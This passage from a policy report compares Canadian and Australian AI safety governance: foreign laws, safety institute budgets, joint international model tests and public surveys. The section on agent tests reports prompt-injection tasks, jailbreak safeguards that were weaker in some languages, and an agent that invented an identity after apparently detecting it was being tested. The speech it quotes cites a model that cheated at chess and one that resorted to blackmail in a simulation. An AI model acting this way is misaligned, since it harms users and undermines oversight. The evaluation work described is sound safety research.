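| Main safety duties | For models with systemic risk: evaluate them, reduce the risks and protect them from attack | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model |
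| Who receives incident reports | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, authorities in member states | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of global turnover | US$1 million per violation |

The Californian company from the earlier example might have a model powerful enough to come under both laws. If it sells the same model in Paris and Ottawa, Canadian users benefit from the evaluation and security work the company had to do, and Canada pays nothing for it. But if the company launches in Canada first, or never launches in Europe, the EU's duties may not apply to the Canadian product. The company could also give European customers safeguards that it leaves out elsewhere.

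Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". Many of these risks, such as a model helping with a cyberattack, would be the same in Australia, but a weakness that affected only an Australian government service might not qualify. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the article names no authority outside the EU. Canada and Australia have no right to these reports, though either could negotiate an agreement to share them.

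SB 53 is less territorial in its definition of catastrophic risk, which does not depend on where the victims live, so 51 deaths in Ottawa would count as much as 51 in Los Angeles. The developer would have 15 days to report them to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state could pass the report to its own legislature, governor and agencies or to the US federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that Canadian officials could read, but it will be anonymised.

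One possible exception is that the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority could be the Australian police, but the wording does not clearly require the developer to tell them.

The most useful things other countries get from California are probably the safety frameworks and new-model reports that developers publish. The Canadian and Australian institutes can use them to check a company's tests against its promises, but it is less clear how far they can rely on these documents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Moses (2026) also points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*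 that no Californian law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

Neither law does much to help the job applicant rejected by a retailer's software. SB 53 doesn't deal with hiring. The EU's rules on high-risk systems would cover a hiring tool sold in Europe, but not until December 2027, and even then they would not require a retailer in Toronto to tell her anything.

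### Where the foreign laws stand in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the AI Office to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Canadian and Australian governments can ask the same questions, but neither has an AI-specific law that obliges the companies to answer.

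Even supporters of the EU's rules doubt how well they work. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They also back the technology stability board that Canada proposed. If European officials can't yet verify the declarations, people in countries that rely on the EU's work should be cautious about them.

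California may tighten its AI safety law, SB 53. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on them, is also on the faculty of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The legislature has not enacted the recommendations. Meanwhile, a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Canadians and Australians who rely on SB 53 could lose its protection through an American lawsuit or an act of Congress in which they have no say.

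Foreign law therefore provides partial protection against badly tested models but very little information about incidents. This weakens the case for copying Europe's whole system in Australia or Canada, but not the case for a domestic duty to report incidents.

### What each side should expect to see

If testing and general law are enough, the Canadian and Australian institutes should get frontier models before release, including those their makers expect to do badly in tests. Developers should also delay a launch or change a model when testers find a serious problem. Regulators should use the institutes' advice to bring cases, and companies should promptly warn any government whose systems their models have entered.

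If the critics are right, testers will get less access to models when a launch is urgent or the US government objects. Released models will still have faults that testers found, and ministers will learn about incidents late or from the press. An institute that produces inconvenient findings may get a new remit.

Europe's experience will be hard for either side to dismiss, because the European Commission has the powers that the critics want. If they are right, the Commission should learn things about incidents that Canada and Australia don't, and use them to get models changed. If it has collected only paperwork by the end of 2027, the case for legislation will look weaker. The claim about small markets can be tested in a similar way. Its supporters should expect developers to delay or withhold models if Australia imposes duties on them. If developers comply instead, Canada will lose one of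 its better reasons for not imposing duties of its own.

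## Budgets, powers and test results of the two safety institutes

Both institutes have small budgets. The Australian government is giving the Department of Industry, Science and Resources A$29.8 million over four years to set up its institute, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to briefings the department released. Press reports put the four-year sum at A$29.9 million. Canada launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help a minister answer MPs' questions.

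| | Australia | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per year | A$7.5 million | C$10 million | A$120 million |
| Per resident per year | 27 Australian cents | 24 Canadian cents | About A$1.70 |

The per-resident amounts are based on populations of roughly 28 million for Australia, 41.5 million for Canada and 69.5 million for Britain. The British figure comes from *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's news agency report on an Australian Senate hearing, and is presumably in Australian dollars.

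At that hearing the independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia's institute would get so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. Britain spends about sixteen times as much as Australia. Canada also spends more in total, but slightly less per resident. The total matters more, because testing a model takes the same staff and computing time in a country of 28 million people as in one of 70 million.

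Australia's funding is also uneven. The institute gets A$3.5 million in its first financial year and about A$8.8 million in each of the next three. It then gets A$7.9 million a year, a cut of about a tenth even before inflation. At a rough A$200,000 per employee, including overheads, that would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computers. This funding has no end date, whereas Canada's original five-year funding runs out around 2029.

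The Canadian institute's annual funding may have doubled in 2026 to C$20 million, or about 48 cents per resident. This assumes that the C$50 million in the June AI strategy is new money spread over five years. Solomon's use of the word "another" suggests that it is new, but the strategy mixed new commitments with old ones. In Australia, Charlton gave a long speech about the institute two months after the May 2026 budget and announced no extra money.

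### Legal status and place in government

The Australian institute "has no statutory powers", according to its department, and neither does the Canadian one. Each is part of an industry department. The Australian institute is a branch of the Technology and Digital Policy Division, and the Canadian one has an office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Ayres correctly told senators that Australia was following the British and Canadian pattern, as the UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department.

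The arrangement gives the institutes a short route to ministers. It also puts the officials who look for faults in AI inside departments that promote it.

Kate Conroy, who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI, runs the Australian institute as general manager for AI governance. The government did not announce the appointment publicly, which Pocock also questioned. In the July 2026 speech, published as *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton named Paul Salmon as the institute's research lead for safety science and said the staff included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, but did not give a headcount.

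The department planned four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows new developments and the harms that AI is already causing.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does related research.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from the rest of government and keeps track of what regulators do about the risks.

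Only one of the four jobs is mainly to test models. The others are to get information to people who have legal powers, which fits a policy of relying on existing regulators. The tracking job is the nearest thing the institute has to a power of its own, because it can record which regulators have not acted, though it cannot make them act. The institute will not advise the public, but it passes its findings to the National AI Centre, which turns them into guidance for businesses.

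### Canada's two research streams

Canada gives C$27 million of its institute's original C$50 million to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity outside government that runs an independent programme for academics. The remaining C$23 million funds everything else, including the office in the department, international work and projects that the government chooses itself.

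In the CIFAR stream, researchers propose the questions. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) says that a council guides the programme, with members including CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes. The programme's co-directors are Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025. Ten received one-off grants for risky research ideas. The other two were longer collaborations, one on fake evidence in the courts and one on AI models that serve speakers of minority dialects badly.

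At C$2.4 million a year, project grants would take more than eleven years to use up the C$27 million. The grants are not the only planned use of the money. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported at the launch that it would also help the three national institutes hire staff scientists. Annual spending may also have to rise.

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out the government-directed stream. By late 2025 the stream had 13 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of AI agents and methods for evaluating models. Work on frontier models therefore competes with many other subjects for money. One advantage of Canada's arrangement over Australia's is that a minister who disliked a finding would have less control over a professor in Toronto than over a branch of the department.

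### A start that slipped by a few months

In November 2025 the Australian government expected its institute to be operating in early 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Officials planned to have in-house testing of frontier models ready by 30 April. On 25 May the institute was still "currently being established", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reported that the institute became operational on 2 June.

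A delay of a few months is ordinary for a new government body that has to recruit specialists and buy secure computers. But it meant Australia had no working institute in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew on the British institute's evaluation when it advised Australian organisations about such models.

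Charlton said in July that Australia's AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier models in its first month "with technical partners", which is somewhat less than the in-house testing officials had planned for April. The partners probably include the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO, the national science agency, both of which the institute names as technical partners. Charlton did not say which models the institute had tested, whether any of them was unreleased, or what it had found. His examples of AI misbehaviour, such as a model that cheated at chess and another that resorted to blackmail in a simulation, came from AI companies and outside researchers.

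### What developers have agreed to do

Australia's best-documented agreement with a developer is the one Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on 1 April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) mostly covers economic matters such as productivity data, energy supply, data centres, start-ups and skills. One clause covers the institute and provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" that promote a shared understanding of what AI can do and the risks it brings.

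The clause does not mention pre-release access to models, a list of tests, a timetable or a duty to report incidents. The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect" and does not commit either side to any later arrangement. It does not entitle the company to favourable treatment in procurement or regulation.

Anthropic's announcement that day described the deal in stronger terms. The company said it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks, and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. Breaking that public promise would be embarrassing, but the promise is not in the document that the two men signed.

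The Canadian institute has a memorandum with Cohere to collaborate on safety research and testing. The government also supports Cohere under its AI strategy. A Canadian developer that wants government business has good reason to cooperate, so this agreement is weak evidence that other developers would.

In February 2026 a person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had previously banned the killer from ChatGPT but had not told the police. Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early March and said afterwards that the Canadian institute would examine the company's model and advise the minister's office, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports that Solomon announced on 10 April that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report.

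Twenty days later the minister was more cautious. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* quotes Solomon as saying that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including sensitive information about algorithms. The documents at issue were the company's safety protocols, and reading them is different from testing a model. Even after a mass shooting, a public apology and a meeting with four cabinet ministers, the institute was still negotiating over what it could see. An inspector with statutory powers could have demanded specific documents by a deadline.

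The British institute also lacks such powers but has had much more access. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute evaluated more than 30 advanced models in its first two years. Canada and Australia are trying to benefit from that experience, and in May 2026 Australia signed agreements with both the British and Canadian institutes to share expertise and testing methods.

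### The joint tests

The fullest public record of either country's technical work comes from three joint testing exercises by the international network of institutes. The network had published no other joint tests by October 2026, fifteen months after the last of these. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what each member did, based on the published reports.

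| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Australia's part | Canada's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three standard test sets, one of them in 14 languages | Not documented | Not documented |
| Multilingual test, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | About 700 prompts in each of ten languages, plus cyber security tests | Ran the Mandarin tests independently; commented on the cyber analysis | Translated, labelled and analysed Cantonese and Farsi |
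| Agent test, July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents; two unnamed open models for hacking | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking puzzles | Ran hacking tests; checked the English labels; suggested extra measures | Translated, labelled and analysed Farsi; helped to analyse the hacking records |

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the pilot. It found that Llama did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Other members gave "input", but the report did not name them, so there is no way to tell what Canada or Australia contributed.

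### Ten languages, two models

The multilingual test checked whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), members translated prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into dropping its safeguards. Singapore ran all the prompts on both models. Another AI model then rated whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of the language checked the ratings.

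Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest in protecting intellectual property. In several languages, including Cantonese, a model would warn the user but still give some of the harmful instructions. The models produced more invented or garbled text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

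These results are useful information about two models that anyone could download, but less useful to a buyer choosing between them, because Vij and colleagues do not reveal which results belong to which model. The main results also come from only one run per language, and in most languages only a few people reviewed the models' answers.

Britain led a separate cyber security strand, which gave models more than 130,000 prompts and ran 40 tasks with AI agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

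### Fraud, leaks and AI agents

The July 2025 exercise was harder to run because agents act as well as answer questions. The testers gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools, such as a file reader or an email program, and recorded every step it took. Two AI judges and a human then decided whether it had behaved safely.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user wanted something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger, which the agent was supposed to ignore. The rest were innocent requests with a trap in them, such as a request to post some tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password.

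| | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | About 46% | About 23% |
| Lowest and highest, by language | 33% and 57% | 14% and 35% |
| English | 57.1% | 24.4% |
| Farsi | 47.4% | 20.5% |

All of these rates were below the rate for the worst category in the multilingual test. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to treat "such simulations responsibly". It seemed to have detected that the tools were not real.

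The larger model's 54% failure rate includes both dangerous behaviour and incompetence. An agent could fail without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to use the tools in a task with a trap. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks. A government assessing the risk would need separate figures for danger and incompetence. The sample was also small, with 156 tasks per language and a single run, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

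Canada's analysis of the Farsi results shows why testers need to distinguish a careful agent from an incapable one. When an innocent user's file contained a hidden malicious instruction, both agents were harder to trick in Farsi than in English. But the Canadian team also found many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and many cases in which an agent finished a harmful task in English but only got partway through it in Farsi. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more careful, and predicted that they would become less safe as their Farsi improved. Developers could check that prediction on every new model.

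The team also tried a small filter model and suggested using such a filter as an extra safeguard. It flagged all of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leakage prompts as harmful, but many of those prompts were the innocent requests described above, so such a filter would also block many ordinary users.

The AI judges did badly, with the better one disagreeing with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. When they disagreed, both judges were usually too lenient. In one task an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. This is awkward for institutes with small budgets, because automatic scoring makes large tests affordable and the alternative is to pay people who speak the language.

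### Australia's hacking tests

Australia did its most substantial technical work in the cyber security strand, alongside Britain and the EU's AI Office. Each of the three teams ran two open models as agents on 119 puzzles, drawn from two sets. In each puzzle, the agent had ten attempts to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The teams then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score.

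The choice of puzzle set mattered most, and most other settings made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Letting an agent process 5 million tokens (word fragments) before it had to stop, instead of 2.5 million, produced almost no extra successes. One model gave up early in about 40% of its failed attempts, while the other continued without making much progress until it ran out of tokens.

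Agents ran into bugs in the test, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models could do. The report contradicts itself about temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt one model's performance, but in the summary of findings they hurt the other's.

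Seah and colleagues say the purpose of the exercise was to learn how to test agents, not to rate particular products. It did well by that aim, but it does not prove that governments are now checking frontier models.

### Who ran the models

Australia ran models in both of the 2025 exercises, but Canada has no documented run in any of the three exercises. On this measure, Adan and colleagues place Canada close to Kenya, which contributed ten new fraud tasks and language work but also has no recorded runs. They caution that "none recorded" means only that the reports do not mention a run. Canada may have agreed to specialise in languages, and the documents do not show whether it chose that role or lacked the means for a bigger one.

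Of the two countries, only Australia ran models in the two 2025 tests, although only Canada had an institute at the time. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) credits researchers at CSIRO's Data61 division, the Gradient Institute and two security and AI firms, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs, among others. The department gave much the same list for the multilingual test in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The reports are therefore evidence of what Australian researchers could do before the country had an institute, and provide very little evidence about the branch that opened in June 2026.

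Budgets have the opposite weakness. They limit how many people an institute can hire and how much computing it can buy, but they do not show whether developers will give it access to their models. Australia could double its institute's funding and still have no right to see an unreleased model. Neither kind of evidence covers what matters most for frontier risk, which is whether either institute can get a new model early, test it properly and tell the developer something it did not know.

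### What each has published alone

Neither institute, in its own account of its work, mentions evaluating a named frontier model and publishing the results on its own. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's first blog post, dated 8 July 2026, advises evaluators on what information to share about their tests. The guidance is sensible, and the contradictory findings on temperature show why it is needed, but the post contains no test results.

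Canada and Australia led the network's research agenda on synthetic content, published in July 2025. CIFAR's researchers have produced more, including an assessment by the Vector Institute in Toronto of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, which the programme supported. Mila in Montréal is developing safeguards for users of companion chatbots. Vector's study is the closest Canada has come to a public comparison of major models, although academics, not government testers, carried it out.

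Two projects were under way in Australia by July 2026. In one, the government's institute was working with the Gradient Institute to study what can go wrong when many companies' AI agents deal with one another. For example, a contract negotiator, a delivery scheduler and a customer service agent might each follow its instructions and still together cause problems that no single company can see. CSIRO led the other project, on how people can supervise AI systems that are too capable or too numerous to check by hand. Charlton expected results later in the year.

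### Whether any finding changed a product, a ruling or a law

There is no public case in which a finding by either institute made a developer change a product. The joint tests were unlikely to produce one because they used models already on the market, mostly did not reveal which model had done what, and gave general lessons to developers as a group. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the large developers' industry body, cites the multilingual test, so people in the industry have read about it.

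OpenAI changed its safety standards in Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, before the institute had examined anything. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the change followed the meeting with Solomon and weeks of public pressure.

Canada's privacy regulators achieved more with ordinary law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* on their joint investigation of ChatGPT reports that OpenAI greatly reduced its use of personal information in training new models and retired older models whose training had broken Canadian privacy law. Quebec's regulator still regards the complaint about consent as unresolved and plans to monitor what OpenAI does next. This is good evidence for the settlement reading, at least on privacy, because regulators enforcing existing law changed one of the most widely used AI products in the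 world. It is not evidence for the testing half of the arrangement, which would require a case that an institute's tests helped a regulator bring, and no such case is public.

The effect on legislation is harder to judge. On 30 April Solomon said of OpenAI's information that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". Ministers had not yet decided whether their online harms bill would cover chatbots. Six weeks later they tabled a bill that covered them. The institute's work on OpenAI may have influenced that decision, though the shooting is a simpler explanation.

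Australia's institute had little time to influence policy through testing. Albanese promised mandatory standards 43 days after it opened. The regulator proposed in November is a separate body, and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* links it to the Medicare breach. Institute officials may have given advice that shaped both decisions. Much of an institute's work is confidential, and even the British one has shared its results mainly with government and the companies concerned, so the institute may have had an effect without leaving a public example. But the interim reading still lacks the evidence that would best support it, a documented case in which the institute found a gap and ministers then legislated to close it.

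## Surveys and consultations: what the public, specialists and business wanted

Public opinion or pressure from business might explain why the Canadian and Australian governments gave up binding AI rules, but no published test result does. Surveys and consultations from 2024 to 2026 recorded both public opinion and business pressure.

### The same questions in both countries

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about a thousand per country on average. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so it began while AIDA was still before Parliament and the guardrails were still under consideration. KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, paid for part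 of the study, but the university team ran it independently.

The researchers assigned each person one kind of AI, such as generative AI or AI in health care, and asked how much they agreed with statements about it. Four of the statements were about existing safeguards, including "There is adequate regulation of AI" and "The current law helps ensure the use of AI is safe". The table shows the combined result for those four.

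| | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to trust AI systems (average, out of 7) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Agree that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 30% | 32% |
| Agree that current safeguards are adequate | 30% | 27% |
| Disagree that current safeguards are adequate | 56% | 55% |

Across all 47 countries surveyed, 43% of respondents thought the safeguards adequate. Australians were the least likely of any nationality to think the benefits outweighed the risks. Average confidence in the safeguards had also fallen since 2022, when it was 3.7 out of 7 in both Australia and Canada, to 3.4 in Australia and 3.3 in Canada. Public opinion in the two countries is too similar to explain why Australia has since announced duties for frontier developers and Canada has not.

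The study also asked whether regulation of AI "is needed". A majority agreed in every country except India, with results elsewhere between 57% and 86%. This is support for regulation in a very broad sense. Gillespie and colleagues also asked who should regulate AI, and allowed more than one answer. Worldwide, 76% backed international law, the route Canadian ministers now favour for frontier models, 69% backed government or existing regulators, and 64% backed a dedicated AI regulator. A supporter of Australia's National AI Plan could have agreed with most of these views.

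A bigger problem with the question about safeguards is that fewer than 17% of people in each country knew of any law, regulation or policy that applied to AI. Most of those who called the safeguards inadequate were therefore judging laws they didn't know about. Some might have answered differently if they had known that consumer and privacy law already cover AI products.

The results give some support to the theory behind Canada's strategy, that people must trust AI before they will use it. People who thought regulation was adequate also tended to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to use it (0.45). But the causation could be reversed, since people who like AI may assume that the law regulates it adequately.

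### Australians after the guardrails had gone

In a later Australian survey, the polling firm Talbot Mills asked 2,010 adults directly about strict and lenient rules. It ran the survey online between 20 and 28 January 2026, about seven weeks after the government published its plan, and weighted the sample to match the population. The Safe AI Campaign, which belongs to the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation, published the results in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) makes it fairly clear that the campaign wants enforceable rules.

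The pollsters asked people which approach they would prefer Australia to take to regulating AI. They then asked anyone who chose the balanced option which way they leaned, "even if only slightly".

| Answer | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules "that limit risk, even if it slows innovation" | 28% | 36% |
| A balanced approach, with "clear rules to protect people" that still allow innovation | 61% | 53% |
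| Minimal rules: "let the market decide and only regulate if issues arise" | 4% | 5% |
| Strict, once the balanced group had to choose | 64% | 69% |
| Minimal, once the balanced group had to choose | 26% | 22% |

Only one Australian in twenty wanted minimal rules, and support for strict ones had grown by eight points in five months. But the balanced option is worded so agreeably that it is hard to reject, and ministers would say it describes their own plan. The survey did not offer the choice the government made, between ten new legal duties and better enforcement of existing law. It is therefore good evidence that there was little public demand for deregulation, but only weak evidence that the public wanted the guardrails.

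A question in an older poll was closer to a particular guardrail, the conformity assessment in guardrail 10. The consumer group CHOICE surveyed 1,058 Australian households in January 2024, and 69% agreed that the government should have an independent third party assess the risks of businesses' AI products before release. But CHOICE was campaigning for such rules, and people tend to agree with a proposal to protect them when they aren't told of any drawbacks.

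In the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where a flight carries about a one-in-30-million risk of death. Few people would ask for less safety than that if they didn't have to give anything up for it, and ministers can't learn from this figure what trade-offs people would accept.

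### Wide support, little attention

The Talbot Mills survey also found that few people had noticed the change of policy. Only 4% said they had seen or heard of any new government plans on AI in the past few months, and only 9% had heard of the institute or the National AI Plan. The 86 people who did remember an announcement most often recalled new rules, safety standards and oversight, although the government had just dropped its main proposal for mandatory ones.

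AI ranked eighth of ten technology issues in personal importance. About 68% called it very or moderately important, compared with 87% for digital privacy and 83% for the future of employment. The list left out housing, health and the cost of living, and including them would probably have pushed AI further down. But several higher-ranked issues, including jobs and misinformation, are partly worries about AI, so a politician who ignored AI as an issue could still lose votes over its effects.

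Safe AI Campaign found that the share of people who thought government should be most responsible for managing AI's risks fell from 42% to 38% between the two surveys, even as support for strict rules rose. Technology companies came second with 27%, although 62% of respondents thought those companies were more likely to pursue profit at any cost than to put proper guardrails in place.

Senator Pocock told ministers they were "out of step with most Australians" on AI, Dudley-Nicholson reported, and surveys supported this claim. The surveys also suggest that ministers risked little politically by disagreeing with the public, because most people had not noticed the decision and AI ranked low among their concerns.

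### The specialists' survey

In late 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian policy and research charity, polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy about Australia's new AI safety institute. According to the AI safety blog Failure First, 77% recommended a budget of at least A$25 million a year, and more than half wanted over A$50 million. A$25 million is more than three times the institute's average annual funding.

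Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents said funding below A$10 million a year would stop them from taking a job at the institute, which gets less than that. A bureaucratic culture would put off 90%. Asked about its mission, 58% wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 31% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11% on the broader harms.

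Neither account explains how Good Ancestors found these people. Many of the questions were put to them as possible recruits, and people who might work at an institute have a reason to want it well funded. The charity has an interest too, since its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) asked the Treasury to establish such an institute, and it coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a campaign for independent testing and clear statutory duties.

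The respondents probably know better than most what testing costs. But an advocacy group chose these 139 people without saying how, so they can't speak for the whole profession. The warning about recruitment is the more useful result, because it concerns what the respondents themselves would do.

### Who asked for what in Australia

The guardrails consultation of September 2024 drew more than 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Most respondents let the department publish their submissions, and *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) noted that 275 were online by 17 October. The department's page doesn't break the submissions down by position or describe a method of analysis. Husic called the support for action on high-risk AI overwhelming, but he was the minister proposing it. *Time-Consuming and Costly*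 (Swan, 2024), an article in The Age, also found that most submissions conveyed urgency, but it gave no count.

Respondents disagreed over which law should contain the guardrails. Unions, researchers and civil society groups mostly wanted option 3, a new AI act for the whole economy. The media union, the MEAA, called it the only option that would deliver safe and responsible AI. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also recommended it, as did CHOICE, which wanted bans on unacceptable uses too. The think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) proposed a specific list of high-risk uses and an AI commissioner to enforce the act.

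Large companies opposed a new act. The Tech Council of Australia, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, told the government that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly" and would confine expertise to one agency. The four biggest banks also opposed a standalone act, Swan reported. The privacy regulator, OAIC, broadly supported the guardrails but also did not want a separate regulator for AI.

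Respondents who opposed an AI act did not necessarily oppose the guardrails, which the government could have written into existing laws under option 1. Some of the industry accepted regulation in principle. The AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), from an association of technology companies, supported "clear, risk-based regulations" provided they were flexible enough for innovation. Some of those worried about AI safety also disliked the guardrails' design. The charity Good Ancestors argued in its submission, *Mandatory Guardrails*, that one set of duties for every model and every company would regulate some too much, others too little, or both.

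### Who asked for what in Canada

Canada held its consultation in October 2025, nine months after AIDA lapsed. The responses show what the government heard before it published a strategy with no general AI law, but they came too late to explain the lapse. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the industry department, ISED. About 83% answered as individuals. Among all respondents, 52% described themselves as interested Canadians, 19% as business representatives, 13% as academics or researchers and 3% as industry association representatives. Businesses, government bodies and non-governmental organisations sent nearly 300 further policy submissions, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Engagements on Canada's next AI Strategy*.

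On safety, respondents asked for risk-based certification, independent audits, disclosure when AI is in use, oversight bodies and penalties for companies that don't comply. Some wanted strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm even if it had not been careless. These requests are much closer to AIDA than to the certification programme in the June strategy. The summary groups them by theme rather than by respondent, so it doesn't show whether businesses wanted penalties too.

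ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. All four companies had a stake in the strategy. There is no sign that this skewed the summary, but the department did not publish its prompts or say how many people held each view.

BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* searched the answers for keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%. The method is crude because it counts "privacy" as a concern about harm regardless of context. The government had also asked about investment and scaling up companies, so respondents were bound to use those words. The count shows that respondents cared about both benefits and harms, but not how many wanted a law.

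The government's expert task force was more divided than the public summary suggests. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the task force's 32 reports with that summary. Nearly all the experts thought trust was essential for AI adoption. Some wanted quick regulation, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment, put Canadian companies at a disadvantage and cover technology Canada does not control. Geist thinks the summary presented this disagreement as a consensus. He relied on AI tools to find the disagreements, but the government published the reports in full, so anyone can check his findings.

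In an open letter, civil society groups criticised the consultation's short deadline and what they saw as an industry slant in the task force, and several signatories set up a rival "People's Consultation on AI", according to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*.

### Who answers a consultation

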